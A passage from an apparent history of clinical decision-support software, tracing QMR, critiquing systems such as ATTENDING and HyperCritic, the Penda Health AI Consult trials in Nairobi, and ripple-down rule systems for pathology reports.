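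These errors support Lipscombe's view that the meaning of a fact depends on its circumstances, but they do not show that a program could never take those circumstances into account. Pople set out to build a successor, CADUCEUS, that would represent time, place and severity. The knowledge it needed was hard to find, because few published studies described how an illness developed over time, and those that did so did it in different ways. Myers eventually remarked that he had already worked on the profiles for ten years and did not have another hundred left for Pople's version.

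### The "Greek Oracle"

Myers and Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, kept the profiles as they were but changed how the program used them. Miller and Fred Masarie, a doctor who had left surgical training to work on QMR, explained the reasons in a 1990 article. They named the consultation model after the Greek oracle, because the doctor brought the program a problem and it returned the answer.

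Miller and Masarie presented the article partly as an account of how their attitudes had changed over ten years of work on INTERNIST-1. With the old program, the doctor only entered data and watched, on the assumption that he or she could not solve the problem. But as Miller later put it, few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when a case is difficult. A doctor may be stuck on one point, such as whether a known disease could account for an odd finding, and an hour-long consultation about the whole patient is a poor way to settle it.

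Miller had a further reason for wanting the doctor in charge. In another 1990 article he argued that people, not machines, understand patients' problems, and he repeats the main points in his history. To make a diagnosis, the doctor has to match a disease to a list of findings, but also learn what the patient's life was like before the illness, how the illness has affected it and how the patient understands what has happened. This may take weeks, and sometimes the doctor can reach a diagnosis only by starting a treatment and seeing whether it works.

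He was replying to a critic, Mazoué, who wanted to reverse the roles and have people assist the computer. Mazoué argued that human diagnosis is prone to many kinds of error, and that collecting the data and making the diagnosis are independent tasks. If they are, a nurse or doctor could collect the data and leave the reasoning to the computer.

INTERNIST-1 itself is evidence against that independence. It asked about the woman's cholesterol only because it had already narrowed the problem to two liver diseases, and with another pair of diseases it would have asked something else. Choosing the next question is part of diagnosis, for a program as much as for a doctor. But this does not establish that the doctor must choose it, because a program that conducted the whole interview would combine the two tasks just as a doctor does. Against such a program, Miller would have to rely on his other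 claim, that understanding a patient requires a broad knowledge of people, which neither INTERNIST-1 nor QMR had.

### QMR's three levels of help

QMR offered the doctor a set of separate tools. Miller groups them into three levels.

At the first level, QMR worked as an electronic textbook. Within seconds, the doctor could see the most common findings in a disease, the diseases that predispose to a heart attack, or the history and examination findings that would best confirm suspected lupus. The program sorted and displayed information from its disease profiles but drew no conclusion about the patient.

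The second level combined pieces of knowledge. The doctor could enter a few findings that seemed important and ask which disease, or which set of related diseases, fitted them best. Miller gives the example of a patient with a fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count. QMR quickly produced 135 ranked possibilities from these. Subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, came first. The list also included acute lymphocytic leukaemia and a combination of rheumatoid arthritis with two of its complications.

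Other tools at this level started from a diagnosis. A doctor who suspected endocarditis could enter it, and the program would list the patient's findings that endocarditis explained, the expected findings that were absent, and the ones worth checking next. This is a form of critiquing, in which the doctor commits to an idea first and the program comments on it. Another tool listed the findings to check for when looking for complications of a disease. For diabetes, these included protein in the urine and signs of damage to the retina.

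The third level was a full consultation like that of INTERNIST-1, but the doctor had to choose to use it.

QMR also made typing in findings easier, accepting "PAI ABD RUQ" where INTERNIST-1 required exactly "ABDOMEN PAIN RIGHT UPPER QUADRANT". The medical content changed much less. *The INTERNIST-1/QUICK MEDICAL REFERENCE Project* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 1986) describes a single knowledge base of 570 diseases that both programs used.

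### What the doctor got back

Lipscombe called this problem-analysis because the program helps the doctor examine the problem and leaves the answer open. Although a list of 135 possibilities is useless as an answer, it can help a doctor who had considered only infections to notice leukaemia, and the doctor can see at once that most of the other entries do not fit the patient.

With QMR, the doctor regained several decisions. She chose which question to ask the program, how many findings to enter and whether to start from findings or from a suspected disease. She could propose the first diagnosis. She also decided when to stop, which in INTERNIST-1 had depended on the scores. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the new approach as "much more interactive and user-controlled".

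Faster tools also made it easier to question a fact. Suppose a chart describes a man as a chronic alcoholic, and his doctor suspects that a colleague wrote this after a single night of heavy drinking by the patient. In the scoring example, the entry adds ten points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis. Removing it could have meant another long session with INTERNIST-1, but with a tool that answers in seconds, the doctor can run the case with and without the entry before deciding how much to trust the chart.

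The people who built the knowledge base still controlled other decisions, because they had fixed the vocabulary and the weights, which determined the order of the 135 possibilities. A doctor who reads only the first ten lets that order limit what she considers, although she can scroll further. QMR still could not represent the course of an illness over time, and Myers listed this among its unsolved problems. A doctor who knew that the pain had moved from the navel to the lower right had to apply that knowledge herself. This suits Lipscombe's division of labour, but it helps only a doctor who recognises the pattern.

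Calling QMR "problem-analysis" and ONCOCIN "problem-solving" also hides a difference in their tasks. ONCOCIN had to produce a dose before the patient left the clinic. A diagnostic program can leave a question open because the doctor can order another test, so it can return control to the doctor more easily than a program whose prescription must be signed within minutes.

### Testing the doctor with the program

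A program meant to help a doctor think needs a different test from the one given to INTERNIST-1. Miller's first principle for evaluating such systems is that clinicians are the people who discover and try to solve diagnostic problems. In 2009 Charles Friedman, who studied medical information systems, developed the same idea into what he called a "fundamental theorem" of his field, which holds that a person working with an information tool should do better than the same person without it. The theorem is a standard for tools to meet rather than a mathematical result, since nobody can prove it in advance and a bad tool will violate it.

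An invented example shows why testing the program alone is not enough. Out of 100 cases, a doctor would diagnose 60 correctly without help, and a program would diagnose 70. Both are right in 50 cases, so the program could help in 20 that the doctor gets wrong and mislead her in 10 that she gets right. If she accepts its advice in half of the 20 and gives up her own correct answer in 3 of the 10, she ends with 60 + 10 − 3 = 67. A second doctor with the same unaided results, but worse at telling good advice from bad, might gain only 4 and lose 6, and finish with 58. The program's own score is 70 either way. The first doctor satisfies Friedman's theorem because she does better with the program than without it, even though the program would have done better without her. Trials of language models later made this possibility much more pressing.

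The best-known comparison of diagnostic programs from this period, *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994), tested QMR and three competitors, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel, on their own. Ten expert clinicians summarised 105 difficult cases based on actual patients. Each program received the data in its own vocabulary and returned a ranked list of diagnoses, and the experts produced lists too. No program scored better than the others on every measure.

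The study was far larger than the 1982 test and independent of the Pittsburgh group. But it required a finished list from each program, roughly as an oracle would give, so it could not measure any benefit from letting a doctor ask QMR her own questions. Friedman and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 1999, in a study of two systems at several sites. They reported that clinicians' diagnostic reasoning improved with the help of a computer consultation. This is the result the theorem calls for, though better diagnostic reasoning does not necessarily lead to better health for the patient.

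Miller distinguished between testing a program "in vitro", on artificial cases or in an artificial setting, and "in vivo", with clinicians using it for their own patients. He thought in vitro testing was right for a new program because it puts nobody at risk. Only in vivo testing can show that an interface is too clumsy for a busy clinic, or that the advice is not worth the time it takes.

### Diagnosis compared with other kinds of advice

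Computer advice on diagnosis did poorly in trials in medical practice. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, discusses a 1998 review by Hunt and colleagues of 68 randomised trials of decision-support systems of all kinds. Practice clearly improved in 33 (73%) of the 45 trials of advice on treatment or preventive care, but in only one of the five trials of diagnostic advice.

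Five trials is a small sample, and a count of successes does not show how large the improvements were. The review also dates from the 1990s and covers programs of QMR's generation. But the difference is large, and Wyatt had expected it because he thought doctors seldom needed help with diagnosis. Many patients already have a known chronic disease, and a specific test often establishes the diagnosis in the rest. When researchers gave physicians online access to the medical literature, 6% of their searches concerned diagnosis and 41% concerned the choice of treatment.

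Wyatt adds that people had begun to judge decision-support systems by whether they produced useful alarms and reminders rather than by how closely they imitated a doctor's thinking. A reminder leaves most of the reasoning to the doctor, so the trials are consistent with Lipscombe's preference for such programs. They are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that doctors welcomed help with things they forgot but wanted little help with things they believed they could do, much as the Stanford group had found with antibiotics.

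One of Wyatt's own examples is evidence that computers can be good at diagnosis. In Leeds, de Dombal's program for acute abdominal pain combined 55 clinical indicators using simple probabilities. Introducing it in 12 hospitals halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery. The program dealt with a single complaint, in which a wrong decision quickly leads to an operation or a burst appendix. QMR covered all of internal medicine, and a doctor might go for weeks without a case that seemed to justify using it.

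Advice can also fail when something other than the decision is causing the problem. Wyatt describes ACORN, a program to improve the handling of patients with chest pain in an emergency department. It made hardly any difference, because the delays came largely from a shortage of beds in the cardiac unit.

### Why sales faltered

Masarie left the university in 1990 to start a company that sold QMR. A year or two later First Databank, a subsidiary of the Hearst Corporation, bought the company. Alper, who worked on QMR at First Databank as a practising internist, reports in *Are Medical Decision Support Systems Helpful?* (2006) that several hundred physicians subscribed to the program at its peak. Sales then fell, and First Databank issued the last update in 2001.

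Miller hypothesizes that the buyers did not get enough training. Before QMR was a commercial product, his group had given free copies to doctors who attended a course of three half-days at the annual meeting of the American College of Physicians. The doctors expected functions that QMR did not have and were unaware of many of its actual functions. A one-hour lecture with a demonstration was not enough, even for very capable clinicians. They became regular users only after they had worked on their own problems with an experienced user beside them. Miller thinks that First Databank's customers never had this preparation. He offers no sales figures or comparison of trained and untrained buyers to support this explanation, which is convenient for a designer because it does not fault the design.

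Alper gives other reasons. Entering a patient's data and waiting for the result took a long time. Competing programs came to cover more diseases than QMR, though Alper thinks QMR was the most likely to reach the right diagnosis if the disease was in its knowledge base. The profiles had cost the university little because students and junior doctors wrote them for free, but a company had to pay for the same work. As sales fell, First Databank became unwilling to spend what was needed to keep the program current, and customer support declined. QMR's owners had also hoped to connect it to electronic patient records and generate diagnoses automatically, but doctors adopted electronic records more slowly than the owners had expected.

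Alper also writes from memory and gives no figures, but he had no design to defend, and he admits that the product ended up embarrassing him. He agrees with Miller on one point, writing that doctors needed up to six months to become skilled at the more advanced operations, such as critiquing a diagnosis or comparing two competing diseases.

Those operations gave doctors control, but they took skill and effort. INTERNIST-1 was tedious, but after entering the findings its user only had to answer questions. QMR's user had to know which tool suited the problem, what to enter and how to interpret a long list. Many doctors may have been unwilling to spend months learning to do this for an occasional difficult case. Lipscombe suggested in 1989 that programs like QMR avoided many of the difficulties facing medical expert systems. QMR did avoid the hour-long consultation and the doctor's passive role,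 but it did not become part of ordinary practice.

Data entry was still a difficulty with QMR. Miller (1994) called it common wisdom that diagnostic systems do best where laboratory and hospital computers already capture the patient's data, so that the physician does not have to type it all in. Alper remembers a few enthusiasts who made QMR work in their practices. One had his patients fill in questionnaires in the waiting room, which he could analyse later if he needed to. Another wrote a software package that integrated QMR with his own electronic records.

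## Critiquing programs: the doctor proposes and the computer comments

QMR gave doctors a set of tools, and they had to work out which one to use. Critiquing requires less skill from the doctor, because she enters the plan she would have made anyway and the program comments on it. QMR could critique a suspected diagnosis, and other researchers built programs designed around critiquing.

A critiquing program receives the doctor's proposed treatment as well as the facts of the case, whereas MYCIN received only the facts. The program may raise no objections. Douglas, in *Medical Critiquing Systems*, describes the aim as a check on human reasoning rather than a replacement for it. The doctor has to think the case through before she sees any advice, so she can compare the advice with her own plan. This order also leaves a record of what she intended to do. Researchers would have needed such a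 record to tell whether doctors agreed with ONCOCIN's plans or merely accepted them.

### ATTENDING and the risks of an anaesthetic

Perry Miller of Yale University built an early critiquing program, ATTENDING, for anaesthetists. (He is not the Randolph Miller who worked on QMR.) Before an operation, the anaesthetist enters the patient's medical problems, the planned surgery and a proposed anaesthetic. The proposal covers how to put the patient to sleep, whether to place a breathing tube and how to maintain the anaesthesia.

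Anaesthetists often have several reasonable plans to choose from, each with different risks. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Perry Miller, 1983) therefore makes identifying, assessing and discussing these risks and trade-offs central to its method. Miller's program, ATTENDING, links each choice to the risks it carries for patients with particular problems, and rates the size of each risk roughly instead of assigning an exact probability. It collects the risks of the doctor's plan, compares them with those of the alternatives at each step, and writes its comments in ordinary prose.

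Suppose a man with asthma needs an emergency operation soon after a large meal. Under anaesthesia, food from his stomach could enter his lungs. A breathing tube would protect them, but placing it can make an asthmatic's airways tighten dangerously, so his anaesthetist wants to use a face mask instead. A good comment from the computer would be that the anaesthetist is right about the tube's risk, but that the mask is more dangerous because it leaves the lungs unprotected. The program might also suggest using a tube with a drug that relaxes the airways, or a spinal injection if the surgery allows it.

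The anaesthetist can see which risks the program compared and can disagree about their size. He may know, for instance, that this man's asthma has been mild for years. If the program had only recommended a tube, he would have had to reconstruct the comparison himself.

Miller complained that other programs were in effect "trying to tell a physician how to practice medicine". The article *ATTENDING* suggests that critiquing may be more acceptable to doctors and may avoid some social, medical and legal drawbacks. These were a designer's hopes, which only use in hospitals could test.

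### Which differences deserve a comment?

Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe described the experimental critiquing version of ONCOCIN in 1983, according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*. The program still worked out its own plan using its usual rules, then compared it with the doctor's. Two competent plans rarely match in every detail, so a program that commented on every difference would soon become unbearable. Langlotz and Shortliffe therefore had it compare the plans level by level, from the general decision down to the individual doses, a method they called hierarchical plan analysis. If the doctor's plan postpones treatment for a week and the program's does not, every dose will differ, but one comment about the postponement covers all the differences.

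To compare doses, the program needs a measure of how large a difference matters. ONCOCIN already had a range for each drug within which a change in dose was insignificant. The invented example below shows how such a range can separate a trivial difference from a serious one.

A patient is restarting treatment after an aborted cycle, and his blood counts are good. His previous doses were 120 milligrams of drug A and 180 of drug B. Under the protocol he should now receive 75% of each. The doctor reduces drug A but rounds it up to two 50-milligram tablets. Someone then interrupts her, and she copies the dose of drug B from the previous visit. In this example, the oncologists allow a difference of up to 15% for both drugs.

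| Drug | Program's dose | Doctor's dose | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 mg | 100 mg | 11% higher | No comment |
| B | 135 mg | 180 mg | 33% higher | Comment on the aborted cycle |

The program makes no comment on the tablets but gives the doctor a useful reminder about drug B. She may still have a reason to give the full dose, and her plan stands unless she changes it.

The program's comments depend on the range chosen. If the limit were 10%, the program would also comment on drug A, and if it were 40%, it would miss the mistake with drug B. A fixed range also cannot account for everything about the patient. An 11% increase that is harmless for most people might be too much for a frail man who barely tolerated his last cycle. The specialists who set the ranges therefore partly determine what the doctor pays attention to, although she still decides the plan.

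### Comments drawn from the patient's record

Having to type a plan into a separate program is extra work for a doctor, and the same kind of work helped to keep MYCIN out of clinical use. HyperCritic, a Dutch program for high blood pressure, avoided this by reading the patient's record in ELIAS, a computer system that had replaced paper records in some Dutch general practices. HyperCritic found the doctor's decisions in the record, such as starting a drug or raising a dose, and checked whether any of them called for a comment. For example, if the doctor had prescribed a beta blocker for a patient with asthma, it could flag the choice because these drugs can narrow the airways.

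ELIAS was built for routine record-keeping, and doctors often leave out facts that a critiquing program would need. For example, a patient may have fainted on the first-choice drug years earlier at another practice. If nobody recorded this, the program may criticise the doctor's sensible decision to avoid that drug.

Van der Lei, Musen and colleagues (1990), in *Critiquing Physician Decision Making Using Data from Automated Medical Records*, examined 142 comments that HyperCritic had failed to reproduce. In 1991 the *Lancet* published *Comparison of computer-aided and human review of general practitioners' management of hypertension*, which compared the program's limitations with those of human reviewers and examined whether the records held enough information for critiques. The group also had eight human reviewers and HyperCritic audit the charts of 20 patients, covering 243 visits. Fourteen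 general practitioners then rated the comments on a five-point scale from relevant to erroneous. This design suited the purpose because a medically correct comment can still be useless to the doctor who receives it. But 20 charts is a small sample, and an audit after the visit cannot show whether a doctor would have changed the treatment.

The same researchers then turned to asthma and chronic lung disease, and tested the idea with people in place of the computer before building the program. In *Simulating an Integrated Critiquing System* (Kuilboer, van der Lei and colleagues, 1998), four people wrote comments and requests for missing information on six patients' records, and the three general practitioners who had treated those patients responded.

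The finished program, AsthmaCritic, was "non-inquisitive", meaning it worked from the record without questioning the doctor. *Computed critiquing integrated into daily clinical practice affects physicians' behavior* (2006) reports a randomised trial with 40 Dutch general practitioners in 32 practices, in which the program's comments changed what doctors did. The trial is better evidence than an audit of old charts because it took place in daily practice, but it measured how doctors monitored and treated patients, not whether the patients' health improved.

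### Alerts that doctors override

An automatic alert is a very small critique. The doctor orders a drug, and the program checks the order against the patient's allergies and other drugs and displays a warning if it finds a conflict. The doctor still goes first, but the program's checks determine when the doctor is interrupted. MYCIN's builders first planned a monitor of this kind for antibiotics.

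Doctors dismiss a large share of these warnings. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Tahmina Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46% and 96%. Reviewers in those studies judged from 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

An override rate alone does not show whether doctors are careless. Suppose a doctor sees 40 alerts in a day and two of them matter. If she heeds those two and dismisses the other 38, she has overridden 95% of the alerts and made no mistakes. A colleague who heeds two unimportant alerts and dismisses the rest, including the two that matter, has the same override rate.

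A doctor who overrides warnings for good reasons is likely to start overriding them out of habit. She is right to override a penicillin warning for a patient whose "allergy" was an upset stomach. But after dozens of such warnings she may stop reading them, and then she will also dismiss the one for a patient whose throat swelled up. Alerts that don't account for the patient's circumstances leave each decision to her but make it harder for her to decide well.

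### AI Consult in Nairobi

A language model can read free text, so it can comment on more of the doctor's reasoning than a check on drug orders can. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has used one this way. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients on their own.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that Penda had started with rules, building decision trees for some common conditions into its electronic records in 2019 and 2020. Adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, although other efforts to improve care took place at the same time. The rules worked well for the conditions they covered, but clinicians saw too many other conditions for rules to cover.

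In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sent a clinician's notes to a language model when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. Penda therefore removed the need to ask. In the second version, the program checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the history, the tests or the diagnosis. It returns one of three signals:

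- Green is a tick that indicates no concerns.
- Yellow is a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up for serious problems, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

A yellow or red signal comes with a reason and a suggested action. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, the clinical officer, thought he had a cold. A yellow box prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high, and she heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case cannot show how often this happens, and Njeri finds the recommendations helpful only about half the time. But it shows that a program can prompt a clinician to reconsider how they have framed a problem, provided the relevant fact is in the notes.

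Penda spent months adjusting the threshold for a red alert. Early versions produced too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required a drastic change in how clinicians took notes, so Penda relaxed the standard. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs such as temperature and pulse. Penda's staff wrote instructions and examples for the model, which did much the same job as the numerical ranges that ONCOCIN's oncologists had set.

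### Fewer errors in the notes

For the 2025 study, Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half, the program ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts would have appeared. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits between late January and mid-April.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the number of visits per averted error that Korom and colleagues report.

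| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are useful improvements, but the raters judged that about half of the visits with AI Consult still had a treatment error. The raters also agreed with each other only moderately better than chance, and they judged the notes without seeing the patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (a median of about 600 characters compared with 490 at the end of the study), and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The result for history-taking is the most likely to have been inflated in this way, because raters can't tell from the notes whether a question wasn't asked or just wasn't recorded.

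Penda telephoned patients eight days later and reached fewer than four in ten. Of these, 3.8% in the AI Consult group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a questionable measure of quality, since those who had received an inappropriate drug were less likely to do so than those who had received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

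OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model runs AI Consult, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Several researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these ties could have biased the results, but an independent test was clearly desirable.

### The randomised trial

The next test followed within days. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial with 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial was more independent than the first study, though three of its researchers worked for Penda. Michigan Public reports that PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it.

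The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or unresolved symptoms. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The direction of the difference changed because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

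The adjusted comparison is fairer, but its uncertainty ranges from 45% lower odds of treatment failure to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that AI Consult prevents treatment failures. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a trial co-author who works for PATH, told reporters that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, because so few patients in primary care get worse.

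The notes improved again. Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with AI Consult. The result for treatment plans was similar. But the trial found no difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure. The University of Birmingham's headline is *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The better decisions are a real finding, but they were secondary to the question of whether patients did better.

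GPT-4o was no longer a leading model by the time the results appeared in 2026. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer versions to reason better and describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Treatment failures would still be rare with a better model, though, and it would help only if clinicians acted on its output.

### How clinicians responded to red alerts

In the first weeks of the 2025 study, clinicians with AI Consult left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as clinicians who never saw the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found that they were generally good and began a campaign to make clinicians use them. Colleagues gave weekly coaching, and managers sent each clinician their personal "left in red" rate and ranking. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among these clinicians and stayed at 40% in the comparison group.

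The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that don't trigger alerts, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because diagnosis and treatment errors in the independent ratings fell further once the campaign began.

The campaign changed who controlled the decision, although the screen's design does not show this. A clinician could dismiss any alert with a click, and Penda stressed that all final decisions belonged to its clinicians. But each dismissal now counted towards a score that a manager saw. One clinician complained that the program marked injections red even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. A clinician in that position has to choose between giving the right treatment and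 getting a better ranking.

The trial that followed had no added incentives. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 71.6% of these responses were not justified.

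If the panel was right, most of AI Consult's red alerts deserved attention, and the main problem, unlike with ordinary drug alerts, was that clinicians did not make full use of them. But the panel worked from records, and a clinician may have had an unrecorded reason for not acting on an alert, for instance that the patient could not pay for a test.

### The costs of going first

Critiquing works only if the doctor has a plan for the program to critique. An anaesthetist who has no idea how to manage a rare disease gets little help from a program that waits for her plan. AI Consult reduces this problem by commenting on the history and the tests before the clinician reaches a diagnosis. But she then gets advice before she has committed to a plan, so she loses part of the benefit of thinking alone. Researchers have since tested directly whether the doctor or the language model should go first.

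A doctor who misunderstands the problem may also record only the facts that fit her view of it. Njeri's notes contained the baby's heart rate. Without it, a model would have had only a fever and a stuffy nose to work from, and its output might well have supported a diagnosis of a cold. Penda's red alert for missing vital signs guards against such omissions, much as Lawrence Weed wanted software to require certain findings for every patient, but it cannot cover every case. In three of the 12 safety reports that staff filed during the 2025 study, AI Consult could not have changed the outcome because the clinician had never entered the necessary detail or the patient had left before care was complete.

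Committing to a plan also makes it harder to change. Penda first considered running the checks only when a patient was about to leave for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the next steps, and taking them back in front of the patient was embarrassing. Penda moved the checks earlier and coached clinicians to write their notes during the visit.

Responding to comments also takes time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits with many signals. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. The extra time may have depended on how hard Penda pressed clinicians to resolve the alerts. If so, the clinics would have to choose between shorter visits and closer attention to the advice.

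## Two rule-based programs in daily use: laboratory reports and ventilator settings

AI Consult and the older critiquing programs leave the first plan to the clinician. Two rule-based systems produced the first plan themselves, and hospital staff still used them every day. One, in Sydney, wrote comments on laboratory results, and the other, in Salt Lake City, issued instructions for adjusting the ventilators of very sick patients. If rule bases fail because people have to reinterpret knowledge in each case, these two should also have failed. The Sydney system is an especially useful test because its builders largely shared Lipscombe's view of knowledge but built a rule base anyway.

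### Comments on thyroid tests

A general practitioner who suspects thyroid disease sends a blood sample to a laboratory and gets back several hormone levels. These have to be interpreted together, so a specialist at the laboratory may add a comment to the report. GARVAN-ES1, a program from the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, wrote such comments automatically. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) reports that its builders maintained it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989. In 1986, Bruce Buchanan of the MYCIN project counted it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use.

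GARVAN-ES1 was a conventional rule base, and it was hard to maintain for much the same reasons as MYCIN. Paul Compton, who worked on the program, and his colleague R. Jansen thought the trouble started with how experts explain their decisions. In *Diabetes expert systems* (1990), they argue that experts never report how they reached a decision and instead justify why it is correct. The justification is accurate and adequate in its context, but it changes with the context, and problems arise when someone stores it as a general rule.

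Suppose a pathologist decides that a patient has an underactive thyroid. The patient's level of thyroxine, the main thyroid hormone, is low, and the level of TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid, is high. If a colleague suspects the pituitary is at fault, the pathologist will point to the high TSH, because a failing pituitary would not usually produce so much of it. If another thinks the thyroid is only slightly affected, the pathologist will point to the low thyroxine. Both answers are right, but neither is a rule she looked up in her memory.

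In *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (1990), Compton and Jansen called their alternative view the "insight hypothesis". Compton still defended the main idea in *Situated cognition and knowledge acquisition research* (2013). Lipscombe concluded from a similar view that programs should return control to the doctor, whereas Compton and Jansen concluded that experts should write their rules differently.

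### Three patients and three rules

Their method, ripple-down rules, builds up the set of rules as the program is used, so nobody has to write a complete set in advance. The program interprets real cases and an expert checks the results. When a conclusion is wrong, the expert adds a new rule as an exception to the one that produced it. The program stores the new rule with the case that prompted it, called a cornerstone case. In the purest form of the method, nobody edits or deletes a rule.

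In this invented example, three patients have the same laboratory results, high TSH and low thyroxine, but their doctors' request forms differ.

| Patient | Treatment recorded on the form | Comment the pathologist wants |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Underactive thyroid likely |
| B | Thyroxine tablets for three years | Dose may be too low; check that the patient takes the tablets |
| C | Thyroxine tablets for two weeks | Too early to judge the dose; repeat the test after six weeks of treatment |

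When patient A's report arrives, the program has no rules. The pathologist writes Rule 1: if TSH is high and thyroxine is low, comment that an underactive thyroid is likely. She doesn't mention treatment, because nothing about this patient makes her think of it.

Patient B's results satisfy Rule 1, so the program produces the same comment, which is useless to a doctor who has been treating the disease for three years. The pathologist rejects it, and the program lists the differences between B and A, the cornerstone case for Rule 1. For example, B is older and takes thyroxine. The pathologist selects the thyroxine, which creates Rule 2, an exception to Rule 1 for patients on that treatment.

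Patient C satisfies both rules and receives the comment about a low dose. But TSH takes weeks to settle after treatment starts, so a doctor who followed the comment might raise the dose too soon. The program compares C with B, and the pathologist selects length of treatment as the relevant difference. This gives Rule 3, an exception to Rule 2 for patients who have taken thyroxine for less than six weeks.

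For each later patient, the program follows this chain as far as the conditions hold and uses the comment from the last rule that applied. Patients A and B would still receive the right comments if their reports came through again. Each new rule must include a feature that separates the new case from the cornerstone case, so a correction cannot undo the decision that the earlier case prompted. Compton, Preston and colleagues acknowledge in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits* that this check is incomplete because it protects only the stored cases. A new exception could still spoil the comment for an earlier patient whose case the program never stored.

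The method also makes experts repeat themselves. Rule 3 applies only to patients who already satisfy Rules 1 and 2. A patient with high TSH and normal thyroxine, two weeks into treatment, falls under a different rule, so the pathologist may have to add the timing exception again there.

If patient C's doctor forgets to write "thyroxine" on the form, the program will comment that an underactive thyroid is likely, and no exception to the rule will prevent this.

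### Two thousand rules from one pathologist

The first program to use this method routinely was PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, which ran at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* gives its history. A doctor training to specialise in chemical pathology wrote about 2,000 rules for it, about 200 before it went into routine use and the rest while the laboratory was using it. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day. PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them, and a pathologist checked the comments.

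PEIRS covered thyroid tests, arterial blood gases (the oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity of blood from an artery), heart enzymes and a range of hormones. *Towards Clinically Useful Expert Systems in Critical Care* (Edwards, Compton and colleagues, 1997) describes it as apparently the only large expert system built entirely by a pathologist without specialist programming help. The paper reports that pathologists accepted it largely because they could build in their own hospital's practice. In a related prototype for blood gases, for instance, the local expert set the threshold for "severe hypoxaemia", a dangerously low level of oxygen, at 59 millimetres of mercury. Doctors at another hospital might choose a different threshold, and a program that fixed it in advance would annoy them every day.

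PEIRS could attach only one comment to each report. This was awkward for blood gases, because a pathologist may want to comment separately on acidity and on oxygen. With five possible comments on acidity and four on oxygen, a one-comment program needs up to 20 combined comments instead of nine separate ones.

Edwards and colleagues built prototypes of the original method and a newer one that allows several comments, using the same 262 cases for both. The original needed 184 rules and 129 different comments, while the newer one needed 109 rules and 22 comments. Over the last 50 cases, the original was right 30% of the time and the newer one 84%. The results show that correcting errors one at a time can be a slow way to produce a good program if the structure of the rules doesn't suit the task. Both prototypes were young, so the results don't measure how accurate PEIRS was after four years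 of corrections.

PEIRS went out of use when the hospital installed a new information system that could not send it cases and receive its comments. Its users had accepted the rule base and kept it up to date, but the program still depended on a connection to another computer. MYCIN's builders had put off making the same kind of connection.

### Reports that nobody checks

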